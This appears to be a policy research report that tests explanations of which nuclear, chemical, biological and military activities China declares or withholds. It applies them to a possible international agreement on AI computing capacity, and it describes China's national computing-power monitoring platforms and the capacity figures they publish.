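The Qinshan power station, south of Shanghai, is a likely example. It has two heavy water reactors from Canada that started up in the early 2000s. The heavy water reactor on China's list is almost certainly at Qinshan, since China has no other power reactors of that type. Canada had good reason to ask for the listing, because heavy water reactors run on natural uranium and are well suited to making weapons plutonium. But the IAEA did not have Qinshan under safeguards in 2023, so Canada's assurance rested mainly on China's promise and the agency's right to select the station.

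These promises restrict what China can do under the 1988 voluntary offer agreement. If China has accepted safeguards on particular material under a separate agreement, Article 22 allows the IAEA to apply them under the voluntary offer instead. China may substitute other material of the same quantity and composition, but the amount under safeguards must never fall below what it promised. If the voluntary offer agreement ended, China could ask the IAEA to continue safeguards on that material. China can therefore withdraw its own uranium from safeguards at any time, but it must replace any imported uranium it has promised to keep under them.

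The lawyers Wang and Xu write that, because China already has nuclear weapons, exporting countries usually want a safeguards commitment only for the more sensitive items. They also advise importers to check whether a supplier is demanding more than is customary between the two countries. This suggests that Chinese companies see listing as a burden and try to limit it.

An imported facility may be on the list because the supplier made openness a condition of the sale. Its listing is therefore weaker evidence that China is generally willing to declare foreign-linked activities, and the influence of such conditions should fade as China builds more of its own equipment. A country that sold China AI chips could set a similar condition, but only for the chips it sold.

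### Reports about other countries

China was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an additional protocol into force. The IAEA records that China signed it on December 31, 1998, and that it took effect on March 28, 2002. In countries without nuclear weapons, an additional protocol requires the government to describe its whole nuclear industry, including mines, research without nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. China's version is much narrower and mainly covers nuclear cooperation with those countries and exports to them.

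Over the previous decade, China had agreed to report more of its nuclear trade. In 1991 it wrote to the IAEA, promising to give notice before exporting more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material to any state without nuclear weapons. An effective kilogram is one kilogram of plutonium, or a larger amount of uranium that depends on its enrichment. According to *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the promise also covered imports from those states. In 1993 China volunteered to report all its imports and exports of nuclear material, and its exports of nuclear equipment. In February 2002, a month before the protocol took effect, it issued domestic rules on safeguards for nuclear trade.

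These reports help the IAEA check whether other countries' declarations are complete. If China reports selling ten tonnes of uranium to a country that declares only six, the agency knows to ask about the other four. The agency learns almost nothing from these reports about what China does with its own uranium.

China's protocol also has no provision for complementary access, which lets IAEA inspectors look beyond the material a state has declared, for example by visiting a laboratory or a building next to a reactor. France, Britain and the United States agreed to some of these visits in their protocols, and the United States was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to host one. Hiroshima for Global Peace notes that China and Russia did not agree to any. The IAEA therefore has no right under the protocol to visit a Chinese site that looks suspicious in satellite images.

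### The weapons complex

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards. They volunteered some non-military facilities, partly to answer the complaint that the treaty discriminates, as Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) explains. China can legally keep its entire weapons complex out of safeguards and say nothing about it to the IAEA. Unlike a gap in the biological weapons forms, this silence doesn't show that China withholds military information when asked for it.

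Published figures on the complex are outside estimates. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that China has about 14 ± 3 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, and about 600 warheads. The panel believes that China stopped making weapons uranium in 1987 and weapons plutonium by about 1990, but China has never officially said so.

In March 2026, China took UN ambassadors and other representatives of nearly 20 countries around the 816 facility, a nuclear plant in Chongqing that it abandoned when construction was 85% complete. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites the unfinished plant as proof of restraint. The tour is a small exception to the idea that Beijing withholds military history. But the ministry chose a site that supports its case, and a tour of an unfinished plant does not show how much plutonium China made elsewhere.

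In the same document, the ministry says nuclear transparency should be voluntary and gradual, and take account of each country's security. It adds that "inappropriate transparency" could undermine strategic stability. China has the smaller arsenal, and Chinese officials have often argued that a weaker power loses more than a stronger one by revealing exactly what it has.

### The end of the civil plutonium reports

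China no longer reports its civil plutonium, so the activities it withholds are not only military. Plutonium forms in the uranium fuel of any ordinary reactor, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. The separated plutonium can be used in new reactor fuel or, if it contains enough of the isotope plutonium-239, in efficient weapons.

China and eight other countries follow guidelines for managing civil plutonium, under which each publishes its stock every year. Each government told the IAEA that it had decided to apply the guidelines, which China did in December 1997, and the agency circulates the annual figures to its members. Although the guidelines are voluntary, China called its reporting a "commitment" in its most recent filing, the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). The promise is thus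 political, like the one behind the biological weapons forms.

The first stock of separated civil plutonium that China reported was 13.8 kilograms, held at the end of 2010. In a note dated September 18, 2017, it reported 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. As of March 2, 2026, it had filed nothing for any year from 2017 to 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*. The other eight countries that submit these declarations all filed for 2024, including the United States, which had missed the previous year's declaration.

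The countries that reported their plutonium holdings for 2024 declared about 379 tonnes in total, more than 9,000 times the last figure China reported. China stopped reporting just as its plutonium industry was about to grow.

*Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings* (Kobayashi, 2025) tracks that growth with satellite images. A pilot reprocessing plant at Plant 404 in Gansu province started up around 2010, but repeated defects probably kept it from running properly until about 2019. China has been building two larger plants nearby. Kobayashi, a researcher at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo, expected the first to start in 2025 or 2026 and the second in 2030 or later. The plutonium is meant to fuel two fast reactors on the coast of Fujian province. China began building the first reactor in December 2017, three months after its last plutonium report. That reactor has been discharging cooling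 water on and off since the summer of 2023, which suggests test runs. Kobayashi expected the second reactor to start in 2026.

Kobayashi notes that China has given no specific reason for stopping the reports. The ministry's 2026 document doesn't give one either. It describes China's progress with several kinds of advanced reactor but doesn't mention fast reactors, reprocessing or civil plutonium. Its remarks on voluntary transparency are the closest thing to a Chinese explanation, but they concern nuclear weapons.

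### Three explanations for the silence

The most worrying explanation is that China wants the option of using the plutonium in weapons. A fast reactor can produce plutonium that is exceptionally rich in plutonium-239, and a reprocessing plant can extract it. The US Defense Department has warned that China might use the Fujian reactors to make plutonium for weapons. China also seems to be building warheads quickly. Kobayashi cites estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China had 350 warheads at the start of 2022 and 600 at the start of 2025. The Pentagon expected it to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

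Whether China would need new plutonium for this depends on how much it already has. Kobayashi assumes that a warhead takes 3 to 4 kilograms and concludes that the 2.9 tonnes in China's military stock would be enough for 725 to 965 additional warheads. That seems too high, because the 2.9 tonnes should include the plutonium already inside China's warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculates the figure by subtracting only what China used in nuclear tests or lost in production from the total it has produced. At 3.5 kilograms each, 600 warheads contain 2.1 tonnes, which leaves 0.8 tonnes, enough for about 230 more. Even if the stock is 3.5 tonnes, the top of the panel's range, China would run out at about 1,000 warheads in total unless it used less plutonium in each.

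This correction also resolves Kobayashi's question about why the estimated plutonium stock hasn't shrunk as the arsenal has grown. Building a warhead moves plutonium from storage into a weapon without changing the total, so no secret source is needed to explain the numbers so far. But an arsenal well above 1,000 warheads probably would require new production, which gives China a stronger motive to use the fast reactors than Kobayashi's figures imply.

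A motive does not show that China has diverted material, and Kobayashi doubts that it would. The fast reactors run on Russian fuel. Kobayashi calculates that the two Qinshan reactors, which came from Canada, could make about 350 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 100 warheads. Using either source for weapons would damage China's credibility with the many countries that accept strict safeguards, and would contradict its declaration, recorded in the 1988 agreement, that it would use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes.

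That declaration is in the preamble, so it has less legal force than an article would. China's supplier agreements probably bind it more tightly. The restraint may also weaken over time, because China plans to fuel the fast reactors with plutonium from its own reprocessing plants. A pledge about Russian fuel would not obviously cover plutonium from a Chinese reactor that burned Chinese uranium.

China may instead have stopped reporting its civilian plutonium stocks because it dislikes the scrutiny, not because it plans to use the plutonium in bombs. An annual figure would show outsiders roughly how well its reprocessing plants were working. The pilot plant is at Plant 404, one of the two sites where China used to make plutonium for weapons, so Beijing may regard even its civilian output as sensitive. Rising figures would also have given foreign governments an official number to cite each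 year when they accused China of preparing to expand its arsenal. China has drawn that suspicion anyway, and Kobayashi holds Beijing partly responsible for it.

An administrative lapse could also explain a year or two of missing reports, but it is a much less believable explanation for eight years in a row. China's first missing report, for the end of 2017, would have covered a few dozen kilograms at most, from a pilot plant that barely worked. An official might have missed a deadline that had no legal force, and skipping the report could then have become a habit. But during those eight years China kept filing its chemical declarations and biological forms, and foreign experts drew attention to the missing reports.

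China most likely stopped reporting deliberately, to avoid scrutiny. The missing reports can't show whether it also has weapons in mind, since they would be missing in either case. China had itself classified the material as civilian, and it stopped reporting it as the material was becoming more useful to China. No treaty required the reports, and inspectors could not demand the missing ones.

Later Chinese decisions could help distinguish between these explanations. If China filed the eight missing reports together, an administrative lapse would look more likely. If it put the Fujian reactors and the Gansu reprocessing plants on its safeguards list, the IAEA could select them for inspection and measure the plutonium, and China would have to notify the agency of any withdrawal. In April 2026, the types of facility that China's foreign ministry said it had submitted did not include fast reactors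 or reprocessing plants.

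## What explains the record

Three explanations could account for what China has declared and withheld. The civil–military explanation is that China declares civilian activities and withholds military ones. The obligation explanation is that China declares what a binding and inspected rule requires, whether military or not, and little more. The strategic-value explanation is that China withholds whatever has become strategically valuable, whether civilian or not.

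These explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. Suppose a private Chinese company trains its best model on a large cluster. China would declare the cluster if the civil–military explanation is right, and leave it out if the strategic-value explanation is right. If the obligation explanation is right, China's decision would depend on whether the agreement is binding, covers such clusters and provides for inspections.

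The chemical, biological and nuclear cases don't distinguish well between these explanations. China's other reports on military matters help, because most are voluntary and no inspector checks them.

### Arms sales and military spending

Each year the UN asks governments to report their imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles, to its Register of Conventional Arms, which dates from 1992. Governments may also report the weapons they already hold and those they buy from domestic manufacturers, according to the Arms Control Association.

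China reported its arms imports and exports at first, but stopped because the United States had begun to list its arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a Chinese province. Deen reported in *United Nations* (November 1998) that China had just withdrawn and had vowed not to return unless Washington left Taiwan off its list. China returned in 2007, after the United States had stopped what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the "erroneous practice" in *UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2011).

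China Economic Review's *China to increase military transparency* says the gap began in 1996, while the Arms Control Association says 1997, perhaps because each report covers the previous calendar year. If China's last report before the gap covered 1996 and its first report after it covered 2006, the register lacks nine years of Chinese data.

China left the register because of a dispute over Taiwan's status, and nothing suggests that it left to hide a weapon. None of the three explanations accounts for this motive. The same dispute could disrupt an agreement on AI chips, because a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones and a US declaration might have to list trade with Taiwan.

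In other years China has reported military trade to a voluntary body that has no inspectors. It probably reveals little by doing so, because the ministry mentions only imports and exports, not the optional figures on holdings, and the other country in each sale may report it too.

China has since joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which the State Council Information Office includes in its list of China's arms control treaties. The treaty legally requires annual reports on arms exports and imports, according to the Stimson Center's *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (2025). If another dispute over Taiwan led China to stop filing with the register but keep filing under the treaty, that would be good evidence for the obligation explanation.

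On the day it announced its return to the register, China promised to send the UN its military spending every year (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007)). The State Council Information Office says China has done so ever since. The official budget for 2007 was $44.94 billion, up 17.8% from the year before. The US government's estimate was higher (The Japan Times' *China opens window on military* (2007)). Beijing decides what counts as military spending, and outsiders can't inspect a budget total to see what it leaves out. A single national figure for computing capacity would have the same weakness.

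### Test monitoring and the alleged test of 2020

China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it isn't in force. The organisation preparing for the treaty already runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. According to the State Council Information Office, the organisation has certified five seismic and radionuclide stations in China since December 2016, and an infrasound station at Kunming in August 2025. The first certification came 20 years after China signed the treaty.

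Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, said in October 2020 that China was sending the network "simultaneous, on-time data" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant*, 2020). In its 2020 compliance report, the State Department had accused China of frequently blocking that data. If Fu was right, China was voluntarily helping outsiders watch for nuclear tests, including its own.

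In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. This was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had said the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

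A seismic event did occur that day. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave its magnitude as 2.75, and a station in Kazakhstan detected it, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that the test-ban organisation recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, more than 100 kilometres from China's former test site at Lop Nur. The organisation's network can identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. Both events were far below that, so it could not establish what caused them.

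The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found that the signal had strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

Decoupling makes the question harder. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report saying that a cavity in rock could reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton test might look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force.

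Yeaw returned to Geneva later that month with what he called declassified details, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the U.S. State Department's unclassified compliance report had identified no new problems with any country's testing moratorium, although it repeated older concerns about China and Russia. Officials may have been holding back secret evidence at the time. The public evidence is consistent with either a small explosion or an earthquake, so the event can't count as something China withheld.

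### Thirteen cases

The table leaves out the alleged test but includes the alleged biological weapons programme, which probably existed. "Political" means China's commitment is not legally binding, and "inspection" means foreign inspectors can check what China declares.

| Activity | Civilian or military | Rule | Inspection | Foreign partner | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical factories | Civilian | Binding | Yes | Some | Yes, with at least one apparent gap |
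| Former chemical weapons plants | Military | Binding | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Army chemical defence laboratory | Military | Binding | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical weapons left by Japan | Military | Binding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alleged biological weapons programme | Military | Political | No | None known | No |
| Marine toxin research | Mixed | Political | No | None known | No |
| 30 nuclear facilities | Civilian | Voluntary to list, then binding | Two facilities in 2023 | Some | Yes |
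| Two other centrifuge enrichment plants | Civilian, at former weapons sites | Voluntary | No | Unclear | No |
| Nuclear weapons complex | Military | None | No | No | No |
| Civil plutonium since 2017 | Civilian | Political | No | No | No |
| Arms imports and exports | Military | Voluntary | No | Yes | Yes, with a gap of about nine years |
| Military spending | Military | Voluntary | No | No | Yes, since 2007 |
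| Test-monitoring data | Civilian stations, military subject | Treaty not in force | Stations certified | Yes | Yes, by China's account |

The distinction between civilian and military activities explains China's record poorly. It fits the ordinary factories, the civilian reactors and the weapons complex, but China has also declared former weapons plants, a working army laboratory, its arms trade and its military budget, and it has stopped declaring civil plutonium. The two enrichment plants missing from its declarations don't fit either, unless Beijing considers them military because of what is next to them.

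The distinction between civilian and military activities explains the record better when combined with whether another country is involved. China has declared its arms trade and the weapons Japan left behind, which are military matters that involve other countries. Those countries already knew something about what China declared, since Japan had left the weapons and every arms deal has a buyer and a seller. China may declare such things because an omission would be easy to catch, or because it gains from declaring them, as it does when Japan has to pay.

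China does not always withhold military history either. Wu Riqiang, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in the Carnegie Endowment book *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* that since the 1980s China has published official histories and leaders' memoirs covering most of its nuclear weapons programme. In the 1980s and 1990s, American visitors saw nearly all the sites where China developed nuclear weapons, as well as its test sites, and China knew that some of them were intelligence officers. Wu attributes this openness to the relatively high trust between the two countries. The exchanges stopped after a 1999 US congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and later American attempts to restart them failed.

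The obligation explanation fits the record better. China declared all four chemical items, including the three military ones, under a treaty with inspectors. It withheld the biological programme and the toxin research from forms that nobody inspects. It has no duty to report its weapons complex or the two enrichment plants, and no legal duty to report its plutonium. Even the apparently undeclared drug factory is not necessarily strong evidence against this explanation, since officials may not have known about it.

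Its weak point is the claim that China declares "little more" than it must. No treaty required China to list 30 nuclear facilities, send its budget to the UN or share data from its monitoring stations. China also reported its civil plutonium for years before stopping. It volunteers a fair amount of information when it loses little by doing so.

The strategic-value explanation fits the plutonium case best, because China stopped reporting just as it was building the plants and reactors that would make the material useful. It also explains why China could admit to chemical weapons it had already given up. But it does not fit the old biological programme, which China still denies. If that programme ended in the 1980s, it should have little strategic value now. China more likely denies it because an admission would be embarrassing and might reveal a treaty violation. The explanation also does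 not fit the Shaanxi enrichment plant and the advanced reactor at Rongcheng, which China has opened to the IAEA although both technologies matter to it.

The label "strategic value," like "sensitive" in the prediction about AI clusters, fits almost anything once China has withheld it.

The obligation and strategic-value explanations fit the record better together than separately. China seems to declare even military sites when a rule is binding and inspected, while strategic value helps to predict which voluntary reports it will drop or never file. Together, they still don't explain the Taiwan dispute or the biological denial. The better fit is unsurprising, because two explanations can fit more cases than one.

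### Why the record may mislead

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the cases aren't independent. Four fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the same government officials, with the same habits, handled all four. Judging two or three entries in the table differently would change how well each explanation seems to fit.

The chemical convention also combines a legal duty with inspections, while the biological forms have neither. The record therefore can't show whether the legal duty or the inspections made China declare its weapons plants and its army laboratory. That is a serious gap for AI, because governments might well sign a binding agreement on computing capacity before they agree to inspections. Reports under the Arms Trade Treaty would be a closer comparison for such an agreement, since they are compulsory but no inspector checks them.

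Most of the accusations come from a rival government, the United States, which is the main public source for the claims about the biological programme, the toxin research, the drug factory and the alleged nuclear test. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the Trump administration was using the 2020 compliance report to justify leaving treaties. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the report's biological section covered only Russia in 2018 and added profiles of other countries the following year. Someone who used the report to track Chinese behaviour could therefore mistake a change in its coverage for a change in what China was doing.

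The plutonium case doesn't have this problem. Anyone can look at the published declarations and see that China's are missing.

Undiscovered omissions are a worse problem because nobody can count them. If outsiders had found one hidden laboratory, the public record would show one omission whether China had hidden one or ten. At least some other governments, however, see China's declarations as soon as it files them. A simple tally is therefore likely to make China look more open than it is, particularly about military sites, which are harder for outsiders to find. False accusations make China look less open than it is, as the abandoned US charge about chemical weapons may have done.

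### What other states do

Some of China's secrecy is ordinary, since all five recognised nuclear-weapon states keep their military sites outside safeguards. Much civil plutonium is also outside safeguards. Of the 379 tonnes that governments declared for the end of 2024, only about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

Russia's, Iran's and North Korea's biological forms are no better than China's, if the State Department is right. Russia files every year but always reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. In 1992 President Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme, and Washington regards Russia's forms since then as incomplete and misleading. Iran has filed only twice since 2011. North Korea filed once, in 1990, to say that it had nothing to report. China files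 every year, so its problem is the content of its forms. Unlike Russia, it has never even partly acknowledged a past programme.

The United States has also missed reports. It submitted no civil plutonium declaration for 2023, although its declaration for 2024 included some of the missing figures. In 2023 it also stopped sending Russia the twice-yearly data required by New START, a treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. The US government called this a lawful response to Russian violations and offered to resume sending the data if Russia complied again. So China isn't the only country that stops reporting in protest, and bad enough relations can end reporting even when a binding treaty requires it and provides for inspections.

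China has sometimes been easier to inspect than the United States. During the chemical weapons negotiations, China wanted tighter limits on inspections than the United States did. But according to Wu, the US Senate later added restrictions when it approved the treaty, while the Chinese government and Chinese companies welcomed inspectors. This is a Chinese scholar's account, but it fits the large number of inspections China has received. It also suggests that China's caution while negotiating an AI agreement would be a poor predictor of how it behaved afterwards.

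Beijing says it wants binding rules for biology too. The State Council Information Office calls for a legal protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with "an effective verification mechanism". Making that call places no obligation on China while the talks are stalled. If governments agreed on a protocol, China's first declaration under it would be a good test of the obligation explanation.

Three features of China's record still stand out after these comparisons. China is the only one of the nine countries in the plutonium guidelines that has stopped reporting. It left the arms register in 1998, while the four other major suppliers stayed. It also keeps the size of its nuclear arsenal secret, whereas the United States and Russia exchanged detailed figures under their treaties, and Britain and France have published how many missiles they have.

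### The Chinese case for opacity

Chinese officials and scholars defend secrecy about China's arsenal by arguing that openness favours the strong. In Wu's account, the United States and Russia can reveal the size of their arsenals, and even the coordinates of their bases, because each has too many weapons for the other to destroy. Britain and France can publish their numbers because they always have a quiet submarine hidden at sea. When Wu wrote the chapter, China had a small force, kept its land-based missiles off alert and could not build quiet submarines. It couldn't be sure of hitting back after an attack, so it relied on its rivals doubting that they could destroy its whole force.

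Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls this "first strike uncertainty". In a simplified example, an attacker that knows of 20 missile sites and has a 90% chance of destroying each one has about a 12% chance of destroying them all (0.9<sup>20</sup>). Those odds might tempt a reckless government in a crisis. But if China might have another five sites that the attacker can't locate, the attacker can't rely on that calculation, even if the five don't exist. A country with 1,000 sites doesn't need this uncertainty, because it could publish every location and still expect about 100 to survive.

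China's experience of arms control supports the same conclusion, according to Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to bring China into a partial test ban before China had tested a weapon. When China signed the full ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050, so the ban preserved a large American lead. China came to see arms control as a way for stronger countries to hold it back. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes the resulting tradition as putting military development ahead of reassurance and maintaining a high level of secrecy.

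The other half of the Chinese argument is that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. Wu notes that the United States worries about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not Britain's. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and Chinese officials present this as the clearest policy of any nuclear power. Fu said in the 2020 interview that China needed a "certain degree of ambiguity" about numbers, and that nobody could expect it to be open about both doctrine and numbers. The 2025 white paper likewise says that transparency in "intentions and policies" matters most in practice. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, interprets this as a refusal to reveal more about China's weapons or where they are.

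Some Chinese writers also see the demand for openness as a trap. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, whom Wu cites, argue that Washington gains most when a rival refuses, because it can then criticise the rival's secrecy and justify stronger measures against it. If Chinese negotiators agree, they might regard an American proposal to exchange figures on AI clusters as an attempt to embarrass them.

The usual Western reply is that intentions can change quickly and governments can lie about them, while armed forces take years to build. A promise of no first use gives other countries nothing to count. Oliker, Staerk and colleagues add that deterrence requires some openness, since a country can deter an attacker only by convincing it that a terrible response is possible. Wu partly agrees. He thinks revealing the rough size of China's arsenal would not help anyone launch a disarming strike, and that announcing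 new missiles can strengthen deterrence.

Secrecy also hurts China, because it has led some foreign scholars to believe that China has far more warheads than it does and therefore to oppose cuts in their own countries' arsenals. Wu also complains that China classifies too much information and lacks procedures for declassifying it. The headquarters of its missile force did not appear on any map, although foreign leaders had visited it several times. Some of China's omissions may therefore come from habit rather than calculation about what an adversary would learn.

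The argument about survival is strongest for the number and location of missiles. It doesn't justify denying a biological programme that ended decades ago. It is also a poor defence of the missing plutonium reports, because national totals would not have helped an attacker find targets. Those totals might have helped foreign analysts estimate how many warheads China could build, but Wu thinks a rough ceiling on that number is harmless.

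Some Chinese scholars have expected secrecy to ease as China becomes stronger. Li Bin, another arms control specialist, argued that China would come to depend on hiding where its weapons are and could stop hiding how many it has. Its stockpile has since more than doubled from about 260 warheads in 2015, according to estimates Wu cites, and it has been building 320 missile silos. China has shown small signs of change, such as notifying some countries in September 2024 before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. But it still publishes no warhead total, and the plutonium reports stopped during the same decade.

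Wu now thinks China should put more weight on reassuring other countries. He says it is reluctant because Chinese strategists still doubt their weapons would survive, since the United States is developing better ways to attack them, as well as missile defences. If he is right, a larger arsenal won't make China more open if American capabilities grow too.

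## Civilian computing capacity that Beijing already counts

China's government already collects much of the information that a declaration of civilian computing capacity would contain, for reasons unrelated to arms control. Companies in eastern cities want more computing power than those cities can house cheaply, while western provinces have land and electricity but few customers. Officials want to send work from east to west, so they need to know where the computers are and how busy they are.

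### One network, two monitoring platforms

The national computing power network grew out of "East Data, West Computing", a programme that began in 2022. The network consists of data centres with many owners, fast connections between them, and software that is supposed to send each job to a suitable centre. In 人民日报's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), Gao Wen, director of Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, compares it to an electricity grid, which lets a power station with a surplus sell to a region with a shortage. The government has designated eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres within them.

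A National Data Administration official interviewed in 环球网's *促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* said that the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the data administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology lead the work, together with the cyberspace and energy regulators.

Two of these bodies have their own monitoring systems. The data administration's test platform, at Pengcheng Laboratory, covers the ten clusters and some computing outside the hubs, and shows where capacity is, how heavily it is loaded and how much is in use, according to Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*. The industry ministry backs a separate China Computing Power Platform. Ten provinces had linked their own platforms to it by August 2025, and the plan then was to link all 31 by 2028 (Zhu (2025), in *First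 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*).

All 31 provinces had joined the ministry's platform by September 2026, according to *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026). The article concedes that China had lacked a clear count of its computing resources and that monitoring had lagged behind events. Some computing centres in a linked province may not report to the provincial platform, so the province may not be fully monitored. It is also unclear how far the ministry's platform overlaps with the data administration's, which supplies the published figures on monitored capacity.

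### How a computing centre joins

The industry ministry's system of regional connection nodes has the clearest procedure, set out in *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*. A company with computing power to sell registers with a regional service centre and receives a unique identifier for its equipment. The equipment enters the regional register after a filing with the national node. The company then connects its systems through a standard interface, and the regional node sends monitoring data to the national node. Local branches of the communications regulator run the identifier and safety-monitoring systems. The government had approved 17 regional nodes by mid-2026, according to 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026).

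The data administration seems to add many centres to its platform at once by signing up the organisations that already schedule work for them. More than 20 of these organisations had joined by August 28, 2026 (第一财经, *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻*, 2026).

Joining the national computing network appears to be voluntary for private companies. The industry ministry's interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to link the country's "public" computing power by 2028, starting with what the leading companies offer. "Public" seems to mean open to outside customers, whoever owns the machines. The plan encourages companies to take part and sets no penalty for staying out. In June 2026 the planning agency said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

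A company may still find it hard to refuse. Local governments overbuilt data centres, many of which ran at only 20–30% of capacity in 2025, and the planning agency responded by examining new projects more strictly (Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*). An owner that needs the agency's approval for its next data centre has a reason to cooperate. State-owned telecoms operators, which are helping to build the network, have even less freedom to stay out.

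### What officials can know about a site

The city of Xiamen has published the technical specification for its own scheduling platform, 厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025). Under this specification, computing centres must report every AI card daily, with its brand, model, rated speed and server. They must also give each customer's name, official registration code and industry, and how much computing the customer rented that day, divided between Nvidia and Chinese chips. For every hour, they report how heavily each customer used the processors, memory, storage and network. A separate part covers contracts.

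This is far more than an arms control agreement would probably ask for. An inspector with the hourly records could look for a customer that kept thousands of cards almost fully busy for two months, which might indicate a large training run.

Xiamen's specification is not a national rule, and it doesn't show how many centres comply. The national interconnection plan requires less information. Its identifiers record each resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. Officials in Beijing may therefore know where a centre is and what kind of computing it offers without knowing who its customers are.

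Even the detailed records could overstate capacity. The Xiamen specification requires a centre to report the top of the range if a card's rated speed is a range. It also gives the unit as "T", for trillions of operations a second, without stating the precision. Its sample entries list two Huawei cards, the Atlas 300T Pro and the Atlas 300I Duo, at 280 T each. According to Huawei's specifications, the Pro reaches that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but the Duo reaches it only in 8-bit arithmetic and is rated at 140 T in 16-bit. The entries are only illustrations, but a centre that copied them would report double the 16-bit capacity of its Duo cards.

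### Counted, monitored and schedulable

Chinese officials publish three figures that are easy to confuse. The national total is all the AI computing capacity officials believe the country has. Monitored capacity is the part that sends data to the data administration's platform. Schedulable capacity is the much smaller part that the platform can send work to.

CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the national total was 1.88 million PFLOPS at 16-bit precision at the end of March 2026, and that the platform monitored 1.37 million of it. The total reached 2.185 million PFLOPS in June, as 经济参考报 reported, and the data administration gave the monitored capacity as 1.45 million on August 28. In *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, the Xinhua reporters 周 and 赵 (2026) quote an industry ministry official who put the total at 2.592 million at the end of September, up 146% in a year.

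| Date | National total (million PFLOPS) | Monitored (million PFLOPS) | Total in H100-equivalents (millions) | Unmonitored in H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.788 | – | 0.80 | – |
| December 2025 | 1.59 | – | 1.61 | – |
| March 2026 | 1.88 | 1.37 | 1.90 | 0.52 |
| June 2026 | 2.185 | 1.45 (August 28) | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| September 2026 | 2.592 | – | 2.62 | – |

The totals come from two agencies but form a smooth series, so the agencies probably use the same underlying count. The 177% growth the ministry reported for the year to June 2026 is also consistent with its figure for June 2025.

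Monitoring hasn't kept up with construction. Total capacity grew by about 305,000 PFLOPS between March and June, while monitored capacity grew by 80,000 between spring and late August. The monitored share fell from about 73% to 66%. If the platform added no capacity in September, the monitored share was 56% at the end of that month, and unmonitored capacity was about 1.15 million H100-equivalents.

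Officials included the unmonitored centres in the total they published, so this gap isn't evidence of concealment. A secret cluster would probably be missing from both figures and so wouldn't affect the gap. Some of the unmonitored centres may be too new to have connected, and others may belong to companies that don't sell computing to outsiders. Remote locations explain only part of the gap. In March the eight hubs held more than 80% of national capacity, or at least 1.5 million PFLOPS, and the platform monitored 1.37 million in the whole country, so at least 130,000 PFLOPS inside the hubs must have been unmonitored.

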